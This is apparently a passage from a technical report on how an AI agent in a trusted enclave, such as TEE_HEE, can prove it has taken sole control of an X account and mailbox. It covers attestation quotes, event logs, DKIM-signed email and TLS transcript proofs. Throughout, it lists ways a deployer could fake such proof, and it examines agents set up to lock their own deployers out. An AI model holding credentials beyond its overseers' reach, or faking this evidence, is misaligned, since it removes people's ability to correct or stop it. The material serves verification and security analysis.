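Finding this requires examining the container image and the manifest for certificates, browser options, and permitted settings that affect the certificates or browser options. For example, `SSL_CERT_FILE` replaces the list of certificate authorities that many programs trust, and dstack's compose hash would cover the variable's name but not its value.

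### Complete checks

TEE_HEE's quote fails the fourth premise, because the software requested it before removing the phone number, connected apps and sessions.

Checks can also pass by accident. If a script looks for a "remove phone number" button and doesn't find one, the account may have no phone number, or X may have redesigned the page. The script should require something that appears only when there is no number, such as an invitation to add one, and stop if it finds neither the button nor the invitation. Even then, it can miss access that X's pages don't show, such as unlisted sessions.

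### Other programs that can request the quote

According to Phala, a container needs only the dstack socket to request quotes with report data of its choice. *Portrait of a TEE* warns that such data is "easily faked". Phala's *API Reference* shows how short the request is. For TEE_HEE's account name, written in hexadecimal, it would look like this on current dstack:

`GetQuote?report_data=0x7465655f6865655f6865`

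A deployer could add a second container that sends this request before anyone has changed a password. The resulting quote would come from the same CVM and have the same measurements as a quote requested by the intended program. A verifier can see the extra container in the manifest, and should reject any manifest that gives more than one container access to the socket.

The deployer might also get the agent itself to make the request. If the agent offers quotes at a web address and copies each verifier's challenge unchanged into the report data, the deployer can send `tee_hee_he` as the challenge. Hashing the data with a different label for each purpose prevents this, as it does for wallet quotes.

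### Runtime events and signed logs

One quote with a name in it gives no detail about what the program did. For more, the program can add an event to RTMR3 after each step. zkSecurity lists the main events that dstack records at boot, and the agent's own could follow them:

```
system-preparing
app-id
compose-hash
instance-id
boot-mr-done
system-ready
takeover-start          hash of a recent block
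mailbox-password-set
x-password-set          numeric account ID
x-phone-removed
x-apps-revoked
x-sessions-ended
takeover-complete       hash of the signed log
```

Nobody can remove or reorder events without restarting the CVM, so every later quote from the same boot reflects the whole sequence. If the program also records failures, the deployer can't hide an earlier failed attempt.

The events prove only what software reported and in what order. Any container with access to the socket can add an event called `x-phone-removed`. It might also add a second `compose-hash` event to mislead a verifier who reads the last one. A comment in the source code of *shade-attestation 0.1.1*, on the Rust documentation site Docs.rs, states that all dstack events have the same type number, so a verifier can't use the type to tell boot events from an application's. A verifier should therefore take the compose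 hash and other boot values only from entries before the first `system-ready`.

RTMR3 also returns to zero at every restart, so a signed log is a longer-lasting record. The program signs each entry with a key generated in the enclave and includes the hash of the previous entry, so a missing or altered entry breaks the chain. Teleport kept a similar log for its magic show. According to *TEE-enabled Social Games*, the log was on the Arbitrum blockchain and recorded everything that happened during the show, including Twitter IDs, and the contract accepted entries only from a key generated in the enclave.

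Publishing the log on a blockchain as the program writes it prevents the deployer from running the takeover several times and showing only the best log. Recent block hashes at the start and end of the log help show how long the takeover took. If a takeover that should take five minutes took six hours, someone may have interrupted it.

### A post from the account

The quote identifies the account, and the agent can also use the account to identify the enclave. After the takeover, it posts the public key that verifies the signatures on its log. Someone who set up an enclave with a fake copy of X and had no access to the real account couldn't publish this post.

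A deployer could have posted any key they liked from the account, because they had the password before the takeover. An old OAuth token would also have let them post. Asking the agent to post a fresh random number shows that somebody can post now, but that person may still be the deployer. The post is useful mainly because it stops strangers from claiming an account that isn't theirs.

### Emails signed by X

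Most large companies sign their outgoing email with DKIM. The sender's mail server signs selected headers and a hash of the message body, and the public key is published in the domain's DNS records. A recipient can show the message to others, who can check that it came from that domain.

ZK Email, a project that builds cryptographic proofs from such signatures, has a guide to proving ownership of a Twitter account with the "Forgot your password" email. The guide uses this email because it contains the username and the user can request one at any time. ZK Email treats possession of the email as confirmation that the user controls the account. That isn't enough for a lockout, because two people may be able to read the same mailbox.

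The same email can still provide evidence of where X sends password resets. After the takeover, the agent requests a reset and keeps X's reply. If the signature covers the recipient's address and the date, it shows that X sent a reset message to the agent's mailbox after the linked email changed. This is better evidence than the program's own report because it comes from X. The agent has to either wait until the reset code expires before publishing the message or publish a zero-knowledge proof that hides the code.

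The email doesn't rule out a phone number that can also reset the password, or a forwarding rule that sends the deployer a copy. A notice that the password has changed is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show who made the change, and the deployer can get a genuine one by changing the password by hand.

Old emails also become harder to check. ZK Email's *DKIM Verification* notes that companies periodically replace their DKIM keys, which can invalidate existing proofs. ZK Email keeps a registry of keys on a blockchain, and an Ethereum Improvement Proposal proposes a standard for such registries. A verifier using a registry must trust whoever adds the keys. The agent should also record a hash of the email on a blockchain when it arrives. If X's old private key leaks years later, people could forge emails with old dates, but they couldn't forge the earlier record.

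A deployer who relays the enclave's connection to the real X can pass all these tests, because the events are in the right order, the post comes from the right account and X did send the email. More evidence from the account can't replace checking how the program connects to X.

### Keeping the evidence current

TEE_HEE's launch-day quote shows how evidence goes out of date. The software was due to print the account's credentials on 5 November 2024, seven days after launch. The quote's signature remained valid after that date, even though the deployer could by then log in.

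Phala Cloud's dashboard has a similar limitation because its "Check Attestation" button verifies a default report that the CVM generates at startup. That report predates any takeover the agent then performs, so a green result isn't evidence that anyone changed a password.

An agent can keep its evidence current by logging in and checking the account's settings again, perhaps once a day, and publishing a new quote that contains a recent block hash. A new quote without new checks shows only that the program is still running. Frequent logins may trigger X's security alarms, so the agent could test its OAuth token daily and its password weekly, as long as it publishes which test it ran.

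Repeated checks are good at detecting a deployer who changes the password, because the agent's next login fails. They are poor at detecting a deployer who posts once with an old token and leaves the settings alone, and running them more often doesn't help much.

The verifier's own data can also be out of date. A dstack verifier library on Docs.rs caches Intel's supporting data for eight hours by default, so it might accept a quote for several hours after Intel revokes the machine's certificate.

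If the daily records stop, the verifier can't tell whether the host cut the power, X suspended the account or the deployer took over. The agent should therefore announce a time limit in advance, such as 48 hours, after which nobody should rely on the last record. Missing records are most suspicious if the account keeps posting, because somebody is using it and there is no current evidence that it's the enclave.

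A restart also requires new evidence, because the deployer may have changed settings and RTMR3 no longer contains the takeover events. The program should log in with its saved password, repeat its checks, and add an event containing the hash of the earlier signed log. If the program was supposed to keep its password only in memory, logging in successfully after a restart is a warning sign, because the restart should have erased the password. Either the program saved it somewhere or somebody supplied a new one.

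### An evidence bundle for one agent

Suppose an agent called petrock has taken over an X account and a mailbox with no recovery options. Its bundle could contain these files:

```
record.json        account name and ID, mailbox address, log public key,
                   block hash, hash of the signed log, deadline for updates
quote.hex          the quote requested after the last check
event-log.json     boot and takeover events
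app-compose.json   the complete manifest
vm-config.json     processor count, memory size, dstack version
source.txt         source commit and build instructions for each image
steps.log          the signed log
reset.eml          X's signed email, published after its code expires
post.txt           identifier of the post naming the log's public key
daily/             later quotes and check results
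```

The quote covers the first file through its report data:

`report data = SHA256("x-takeover-v1" || record.json) || nonce`

Phala lists a hash of an application's state as one of the usual uses of this field. The nonce in the published quote can be zero because `record.json` already contains a block hash. A verifier who wants a private check can supply their own nonce.

The verifier then works through the bundle in this order:

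| | Check | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quote's signature, revocation status, patch level and debug byte | The quote is forged or the machine is unsafe, so nothing else counts |
| 2 | The replayed events match RTMR3, the other registers match a known dstack build, and the manifest matches the compose hash | The published program isn't the one that ran |
| 3 | One container has the socket, every image has a hash, and no setting can change certificates or service addresses | The deployer could have requested the quote or intercepted the password |
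| 4 | The source code produces the images, and every path to the quote request goes through the completed checks | The quote doesn't depend on a takeover |
| 5 | The report data matches `record.json` | The quote belongs to a different claim |
| 6 | The signed log has every step in order, and its hash matches the last event | The takeover stopped partway or ran more than once |
| 7 | X's email has a valid signature, the agent's address and a date after the takeover | X may send resets to somebody else |
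| 8 | The account with the recorded ID published the post | The enclave may have taken over another account |
| 9 | The latest daily record is within the deadline, and any restart has new checks | The evidence is too old to rely on |
| 10 | The agent's contract hasn't approved a version that can reveal the password | The deployer may have recovered it since |

In Phala's basic instructions, the verifier checks the report data and the manifest before the quote's signature. The order doesn't matter if the verifier completes all the checks, but a verifier who stops before the signature has only checked text that the deployer could have made up.

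Reading the source code takes the most work, but one person can do it for each version and publish the result. Phala recommends Sigstore, which records the commit that produced an image, for images built on GitHub. It lists reproducible builds as the alternative for developers who want the most verifiable result. Phala warns in its instructions that the dstack SDK has no function for outside verifiers to replay the event log. But the Rust library *dstack-sdk 0.1.2*, documented on Docs.rs, includes `replay_rtmrs()`, so a verifier may be able to use that instead of writing a replay function.

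### What TEE_HEE and Marlin published

TEE_HEE's team published part of such a bundle. Phala's verification guide links to the quote, the source code, the operating-system image and a script for replaying RTMR3. It also gives the three values in that register, which are hashes of the root filesystem, the compose file and a certificate, and none of them is a takeover event.

In the guide's decoded quote, the measurement registers RTMR1 and RTMR2 are entirely zero, so nothing had extended them. On current dstack, they cover the kernel, its command line and the initrd, and a verifier would reject zeros. The early version may have measured these components elsewhere, but Phala doesn't show where. Phala also acknowledged that people couldn't yet reproduce the operating-system image exactly from source.

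The team couldn't publish the full compose file because it contained API keys and other secrets. Phala provided a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash contained a line naming TEE_HEE's container image and its hash. The proof doesn't cover the other lines, so it can't rule out a second container or a setting that adds a certificate authority. The program Phala printed also doesn't check whether the image line is commented out. The proof avoided revealing the keys, but it leaves the third and fifth premises untested.

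Phala's guide also never checks for the account name in the report data, the part of the quote that concerns the X account. Its conclusion that anyone can verify the agent's "full supply chain" is therefore overstated, and checking the software supply chain wouldn't show that the deployer was locked out anyway.

Nous Research's post also still has "(TODO)" where it should link to the quote, the container image and the virtual machine image, although near the end it has a separate link to the attestation. The project's README, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), gives locations for the quote and the container image. The README's Docker Hub link appears to lead to the owner's management page for the image, which other people probably can't open. Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's last change on 7 November 2024, two days after the recovery timer was due to expire.

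Marlin's *Twitter Agent Service* promises "encumbrance guarantees", and its integration guide tells users to request `/verify_encumbrance` from the running enclave. The guide doesn't explain what the reply contains or how to check it. The sample command uses an unencrypted connection, so the host could replace the reply unless the reply includes something the user can verify independently. The program that sends the reply comes from the same "latest" image as the agent and shares a data folder with it.

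This check also works only while the enclave is running, and the sample command rents the enclave for one hour. The guide doesn't tell users to save a quote or a log, so someone who learns of the account the next day has nothing to check.

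## Proving an account's settings with TLS transcript proofs

An agent's daily record can state that X lists no phone number for the account, but outsiders must then trust that the agent's software read the page correctly. X signs its emails but not its web pages, so outsiders can't verify a copy of the page that the agent passes on. A TLS transcript proof would solve this part of the problem by proving cryptographically that a named website sent particular content over an encrypted connection. Outsiders could then see for themselves what X lists as the account's email address, phone number and connected apps.

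### Why a recorded HTTPS session proves nothing

When the agent's browser connects to X, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret session keys. The server then attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each encrypted record:

`MAC = f(session key, encrypted record)`

The browser recomputes the MAC to check that nobody changed the record in transit. This requires the same key the server used, so the browser can also compute a valid MAC for a page the server never sent.

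Suppose X's page shows the deployer's phone number. The deployer can record the session, replace the number with "none", encrypt the altered page and compute a new MAC. The altered recording passes every check the original would. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone can edit.

To fix this, another party has to take part during the session, because by the end the client (the side that connects to the server) has had the whole key. Protocols that arrange this without the website's cooperation are collectively called zkTLS, where "zk" stands for zero-knowledge. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the industry also applies the name to enclave-based systems, which don't use zero-knowledge proofs.

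### Splitting the session key

One remedy is to prevent the client from having the whole key while it could still use it to cheat. TLSNotary, a protocol now developed by a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, does this. TLSNotary (2025) traces the idea to a post on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. *DECO* (2019) describes a similar protocol that works with any website running standard TLS and needs no trusted hardware.

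Both bring a second party, the verifier, into the client's side of the connection. In outline:

1. The client connects to X. The client and the verifier use multi-party computation (MPC) to carry out the handshake together, and each gets only a share of the session keys.
2. They encrypt the client's request together. The verifier doesn't see the text, so it doesn't learn the session cookie.
3. X sends its encrypted response, and the client commits to it. A commitment fixes the content without revealing it, as a hash of the content and a random number would.
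4. The client reveals the parts it wants to show and proves that they match the commitment. It can also prove a statement about a part that stays hidden.

The client must make its commitment before it can assemble the complete key. In *Proxying Is Enough*, Luo, Jia and colleagues identify this order as the essence of the split-key protocols. Once the client has the key, it can compute MACs for a false page, but by then it has already committed to the true one.

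An outsider who acts as the verifier doesn't have to trust anyone else. But an agent's followers can't all take part in the session, and most will look at the evidence days later. A notary can take the verifier's place and sign an attestation, a statement that contains the commitments. Anyone can check the signature afterward, but they have to trust that the notary was honest. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary sees when the session took place, how long the messages were, how many round trips they took and which cipher the two sides used, but not which website the client visited. The client reveals the server's certificate later, and whoever checks the proof confirms that the certificate belongs to x.com.

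Xie, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove*, traced much of DECO's overhead to general-purpose two-party computation that stays secure even if one side cheats. Their protocol uses a lighter computation, followed by a proof that the client behaved correctly. It also converts the website's response into commitments that the client can efficiently prove statements about.

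### Recording the ciphertext at a proxy

The other remedy lets the client have the whole key but has a proxy keep a copy of what the server sent. The client connects to X through the proxy, which forwards the encrypted records in both directions and saves them. The client can't alter the saved records, so it has to describe their contents truthfully.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes how the client does so:

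1. The client completes a normal handshake with X through the proxy.
2. After the session, it proves in zero knowledge that its secret produces the session keys and the "Finished" messages with which both sides ended the handshake.
3. The proxy compares those messages with the ones it recorded. A match shows that the client's keys belong to this session.
4. The proxy checks the MACs on X's response using a value that the client proves it derived from the same keys.
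5. The client reveals or hides parts of the response, as in the split-key design.

Luo and colleagues showed that a system can often skip the proof in step 2, which takes up most of the computing time. They had to address an attack in which the client presents a second key. With the ciphers common in TLS, someone can construct one ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two keys, with a valid MAC for both. A dishonest client waits until it knows the real session key, then prepares a ciphertext that decrypts to a balance of 10 under the real key and 1,000 under a second key. It adjusts the real account so that the bank sends exactly that ciphertext, then gives the proxy the second key.

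HTTPS happens to prevent this, because every response starts with a header containing a status code and usually a date, and both decryptions would have to start with a plausible header. Luo and colleagues counted 63 status codes and allowed for 3,600 seconds, which gives 226,800 possible openings of 54 bytes. An attacker who makes q attempts succeeds with a probability of at most about q²/2²²¹. This defence works only if somebody checks the header, so a verifier shouldn't let an agent hide it unless the system also proves where the key came from.

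### Who must not collude

For an agent, the client is the software that logs in to X. If a deployer runs that software outside an enclave, the deployer is the client.

| Arrangement | Who must not collude | What else the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Split key, with the outsider as verifier | Nobody | A genuine certificate for x.com |
| Split key, with a notary | Client and notary | The same |
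| Proxy run by the outsider | Nobody | The certificate, and an untampered connection from the proxy to X |
| Proxy run by a third party | Client and proxy operator | The same |

The proxy's connection matters because the client knows the session key. Luo and colleagues describe a client that lets the proxy connect to the real website, so the certificate is genuine, then takes over the connection and sends forged records encrypted with that key. The attack works even if the proxy knew in advance which certificate to expect. A deployer who controls the proxy's network could use this attack to forge a settings page. Split keys prevent it because the client can't compute the MACs alone.

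Some systems use both designs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, zkPass uses a proxy by default and switches to two-party computation for servers that don't support proxy mode. Anyone checking a zkPass proof therefore needs to know which mode produced it.

### Flaws in deployed systems

The most serious published flaw is in Reclaim Protocol, a proxy system. Many popular websites sit behind a shared delivery service such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which uses the server name in the TLS handshake and the `Host` line in the request to choose which site to serve. The security firm Zellic reports in *Claim spoofing via lack of SNI/host validation* that Reclaim checked only the address its node had connected to. Zellic's auditors connected to the New York Times's address, put their own site's name in both fields, and created a claim that nytimes.com was serving text they had written.

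Zellic rated the flaw critical and recommended checking both names. If X's pages came through such a service, a deployer could have used the flaw to get a signed claim about an invented settings page without logging in to X. Zellic also reported a less severe flaw, *Improper TLS certificate parsing*, which could let Reclaim's software accept expired certificates or ones with invalid host names.

Reclaim's proxy design initially had no security proof. Kutsenok (2025), in *Unpacking a Theoretical Attack on Reclaim Protocol*, argues that the second-key attack isn't practical against Reclaim, and Luo and colleagues' result for HTTPS supports this. TLSNotary archived the older versions of its split-key software, including the browser tool PageSigner, because of a security vulnerability, according to the project's *Introduction*.

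### Time, data and TLS versions

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the two designs for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, using software outside a browser:

| Connection | Split key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Most of the difference comes from about 30 MB that the client uploads before the split-key handshake can start. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 Mbps and about one second at 1 Gbps. An agent in a data centre will usually have a fast connection, so the split-key design delays it much less than it delays somebody at home. Distance between the client and verifier also adds time, because the handshake needs around 40 rounds of messages between them.

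Long requests are especially expensive. TLSNotary's estimate for a protocol upgrade planned for 2025 was:

`upload ≈ 25 MB + 10 MB per KB sent + 40 KB per KB received`

A logged-in browser can easily send 2 KB of cookies and other headers. If the response is 50 KB, the upload is about 25 + 20 + 2 = 47 MB, or 141 MB for three settings pages. That is practical once a day, but probably too much for every post.

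These figures are a large improvement on DECO's. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of published timings, DECO needed about 25 seconds of preparation and 7 more during the session for a 1 KB request over a 100 Mbps connection.

TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, and the roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary* lists support for TLS 1.3 as paused. Most websites still accept TLS 1.2, and *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) reports that only 75.3% of surveyed sites support TLS 1.3. But if X stopped accepting TLS 1.2, an agent relying on TLSNotary could no longer produce proofs. Proxies that only forward records adapt more easily to new versions. TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026 and reports that real-world deployments already use its software.

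### A proof of the account's settings

Suppose the agent petrock wants to prove that its X account uses the agent's mailbox and has no phone number or connected apps. This simplified session puts all three settings on one page:

```
Request
  GET /settings/account HTTP/1.1            shown
  Host: x.com                               shown
  Cookie: auth_token=****************       value hidden
  Accept-Encoding: identity                 shown
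  Connection: close                         shown

Response
  HTTP/1.1 200 OK                           shown
  Date: Tue, 01 Dec 2026 12:00:00 GMT       shown
  Content-Length: 67                        shown

  {"id":"4821","email":"petrock@mail.example","phone":null,"apps":[]}
```

The agent has to hide the cookie because anyone who has it can use the account. TLSNotary recommends the last two request lines, which ask X not to compress the page and to close the connection afterward.

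An outsider with the finished proof would check:

1. The notary's signature comes from a notary they trust.
2. The certificate is for x.com and was valid at the time of the session.
3. The request went to the expected address, and the `Host` line names x.com.
4. The response is complete, with all 67 bytes that the header announces.
5. The numeric account ID matches the one in the agent's other evidence.
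6. The email address is the agent's mailbox, the phone field is empty and the list of apps is empty.

Without the fifth check, the deployer could use a throwaway account that never had a phone number. The account ID also has to come from X's reply to this request, because anyone can get the same ID from a public profile page.

Outsiders can see the length of the hidden cookie text but not its contents, so the client could hide extra lines there, and one of them might cause X to return a different account's settings. The proof should therefore show that the hidden text contains no line break. TLSNotary's software can prove only a hash of hidden text, so the developer would have to pass that hash to a separate proof system, such as Noir, to prove anything about the text itself.

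### Why absence is harder to prove

To prove that the page contains the agent's email address, the client can reveal that field, with enough surrounding text to identify it, and hide the rest. Zellic's test of Reclaim used a rule that accepted any response containing a chosen phrase, wherever it appeared. Under such a rule, a deployer could write "No phone number" in the account's public biography, and the page would pass even if it also listed the deployer's phone number.

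To prove that there is no phone number, the client has to account for every place where one could appear. Suppose X's real response contained this extra field:

`"backup_phone":"+15550100",`

If the client hides these 27 characters and calls them a security token, the visible part still shows `"phone":null`. An outsider should therefore insist on seeing either the whole response or a zero-knowledge proof about all of it.

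Revealing the whole response is also faster. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the client skips the zero-knowledge proof for such a response, so the response's size hardly affects the time. The client gives the verifier the key that decrypts X's response but keeps the request and its cookie hidden. The agent can't do this if the page contains secrets, such as a token that authorises changes to the account, so it should look for a page that has none.

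Someone who doesn't know X's format can misread even a complete response. An empty list of apps may be only the first part of a longer list, or X may keep a separate list of apps that use its older OAuth protocol. The agent can test whether the list shows connected apps by connecting one of its own, proving that the list includes it, then removing it and proving that the list is empty. It would have to repeat the test for each type of app, and the test wouldn't reveal access that X doesn't show on any page.

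An account's settings are usually spread over several pages, which makes it easier for a deployer to cheat. Each proof has to show the same account ID. Otherwise the client could combine the email page from the agent's account with the empty list of apps from another account. If a page doesn't show the ID, the client can prove that it used the same hidden cookie for every request.

The proofs also capture the pages at different times. Suppose the agent proves what the phone page shows at 12:00 and what the apps page shows at 12:02. A deployer who still has an open session could add a phone number at 12:01, and both proofs would still be true. The agent could catch this by reading the phone page again at the end, unless the deployer had already removed the number. Repeating the proofs at unpredictable times makes such changes riskier for the deployer, but doesn't rule them out.

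A deployer who kept the password has a simpler way to exploit timing. At noon they remove their phone number and apps, link the agent's mailbox, and run a session with an honest notary. At 12:05 they log in again and add the phone number back. The proof is genuine because X did show those settings during the session. But it doesn't show who made the request or who else knew the password, so it can't replace a quote from the enclave that changed the password.

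### Making the same request in an enclave

An enclave can also request the settings page over ordinary HTTPS and put a hash of the response in an attestation quote. *πCreds* (2026) traces this method to Town Crier, a system whose attestation covers both fetching and processing the data. Outsiders then trust the chip maker and the enclave's code instead of a notary.

Checking an account from inside an enclave is usually faster than using a TLS transcript proof. Peer, a service for exchanging between ordinary money and cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks from a proxy system to enclaves on Amazon's cloud and cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one second. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) replies that TLSNotary's proxy mode now takes less than two seconds, so speed is a weaker reason to switch than Peer's figures suggest.

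TLSNotary's main objection to Peer's new system is about privacy, because the system sends the user's login token to an enclave on somebody else's hardware. With a transcript proof, only the website receives the token. TLSNotary admits that it isn't neutral, but the objection is sound for Peer's customers. It has little force for an agent, which already entrusts its cookie and password to its enclave and so loses no privacy by reading the settings page there.

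### What the proof adds when the enclave is the client

An agent can combine the methods by running the client inside its enclave and putting a hash of the notary's attestation in a quote. The quote then identifies the program that requested the page, and the attestation contains evidence of what X sent.

A TLS transcript proof helps if the agent's software misreads a page, because an outsider with the full response can see what X listed. It also helps if someone has tampered with the browser's certificate checks, because the outsider checks X's certificate against their own list of authorities.

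The deployer could relay the enclave's connection to X and copy the new password. A settings proof made after the takeover wouldn't reveal this, because the account's settings would be correct either way. The agent could rule it out by making a transcript proof of the password change itself, with the cookie and both passwords hidden. The proof would show that the connection carrying the new password ended at X, because a relay doesn't have X's private key and so can't complete a session under X's certificate.

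The program would have to protect the test logins the same way, because they also send the new password. This would take some work, since the headless browser would have to pass these requests to the software that makes the proofs, but it would be worth doing because the agent's other evidence can't expose a relay.

Transcript proofs add little protection against a deployer who can forge enclave quotes. The deployer could run the client on a laptop, change the account's settings to what a verifier expects, get a genuine attestation from an honest notary and put the attestation's hash in a forged quote.

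TLS transcript proofs may be more useful for showing where an agent's words come from. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes that agents use them to prove what a remote service returned, without requiring trust in the agent's host. TEE_HEE could have used one for its language model's replies, but the proof would have shown only what OpenRouter sent, which might not have been the model's own answer.

### A notary that the deployer runs

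A notary run by the deployer can't read the agent's cookie or password, because TLSNotary's protocol protects the client's hidden data even from a malicious verifier. The deployer would see only the timing and size of the messages, though it could still refuse to take part.

However, the attestation is worthless to everyone else. A deployer who acts as both client and notary holds both shares of the key, and so has the whole key, as in an ordinary HTTPS session. They can invent a page in which X lists any email address and sign it, without needing the agent's enclave or an account on X. With a proxy, they could sign a false record of the traffic.

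If an attestation quote shows that an honest program took part in the session, outsiders have some evidence that the page is real. But that evidence comes from the enclave, and the deployer's signature adds nothing to it. An outsider should find out who owns the notary's signing key before looking at the page.

TLSNotary suggests running the notary inside an enclave too, so that its operator can't sign sessions that never happened. This makes a deployer-run notary more credible if outsiders can check its code. But if both enclaves use Intel TDX, someone who can forge a quote for the agent can probably forge one for the notary too. If the notary ran on another manufacturer's hardware, the forger would at least need a second attack.

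Requiring attestations from several independent notaries is probably better. If the agent needs attestations from two out of three, the deployer has to corrupt two notaries. Each notary signs its own session, so checking three settings pages with three notaries takes nine sessions, or about 423 MB of upload at the earlier rate. The sessions also take place at slightly different times, which makes it harder for a deployer to hide a phone number between checks. Projects such as Opacity Labs instead have notaries deposit money that they lose if they misbehave, which works only if somebody can detect the misbehaviour.

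A sceptical follower could avoid notaries by acting as the verifier in a live session with the agent. This would convince only that follower, since other people couldn't rule out that the two had faked the session together. The agent would also have to limit how often strangers could request a session, because each one sends X another request and might trigger its security alarms.

### Whether any agent has published one

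Neither of the two well-documented takeovers seems to have produced a transcript proof. The evidence from TEE_HEE's team includes no page from X, and Marlin's guide doesn't mention a notary or a recorded session with X. It is unclear whether any other agent has published a transcript proof of a password rotation.
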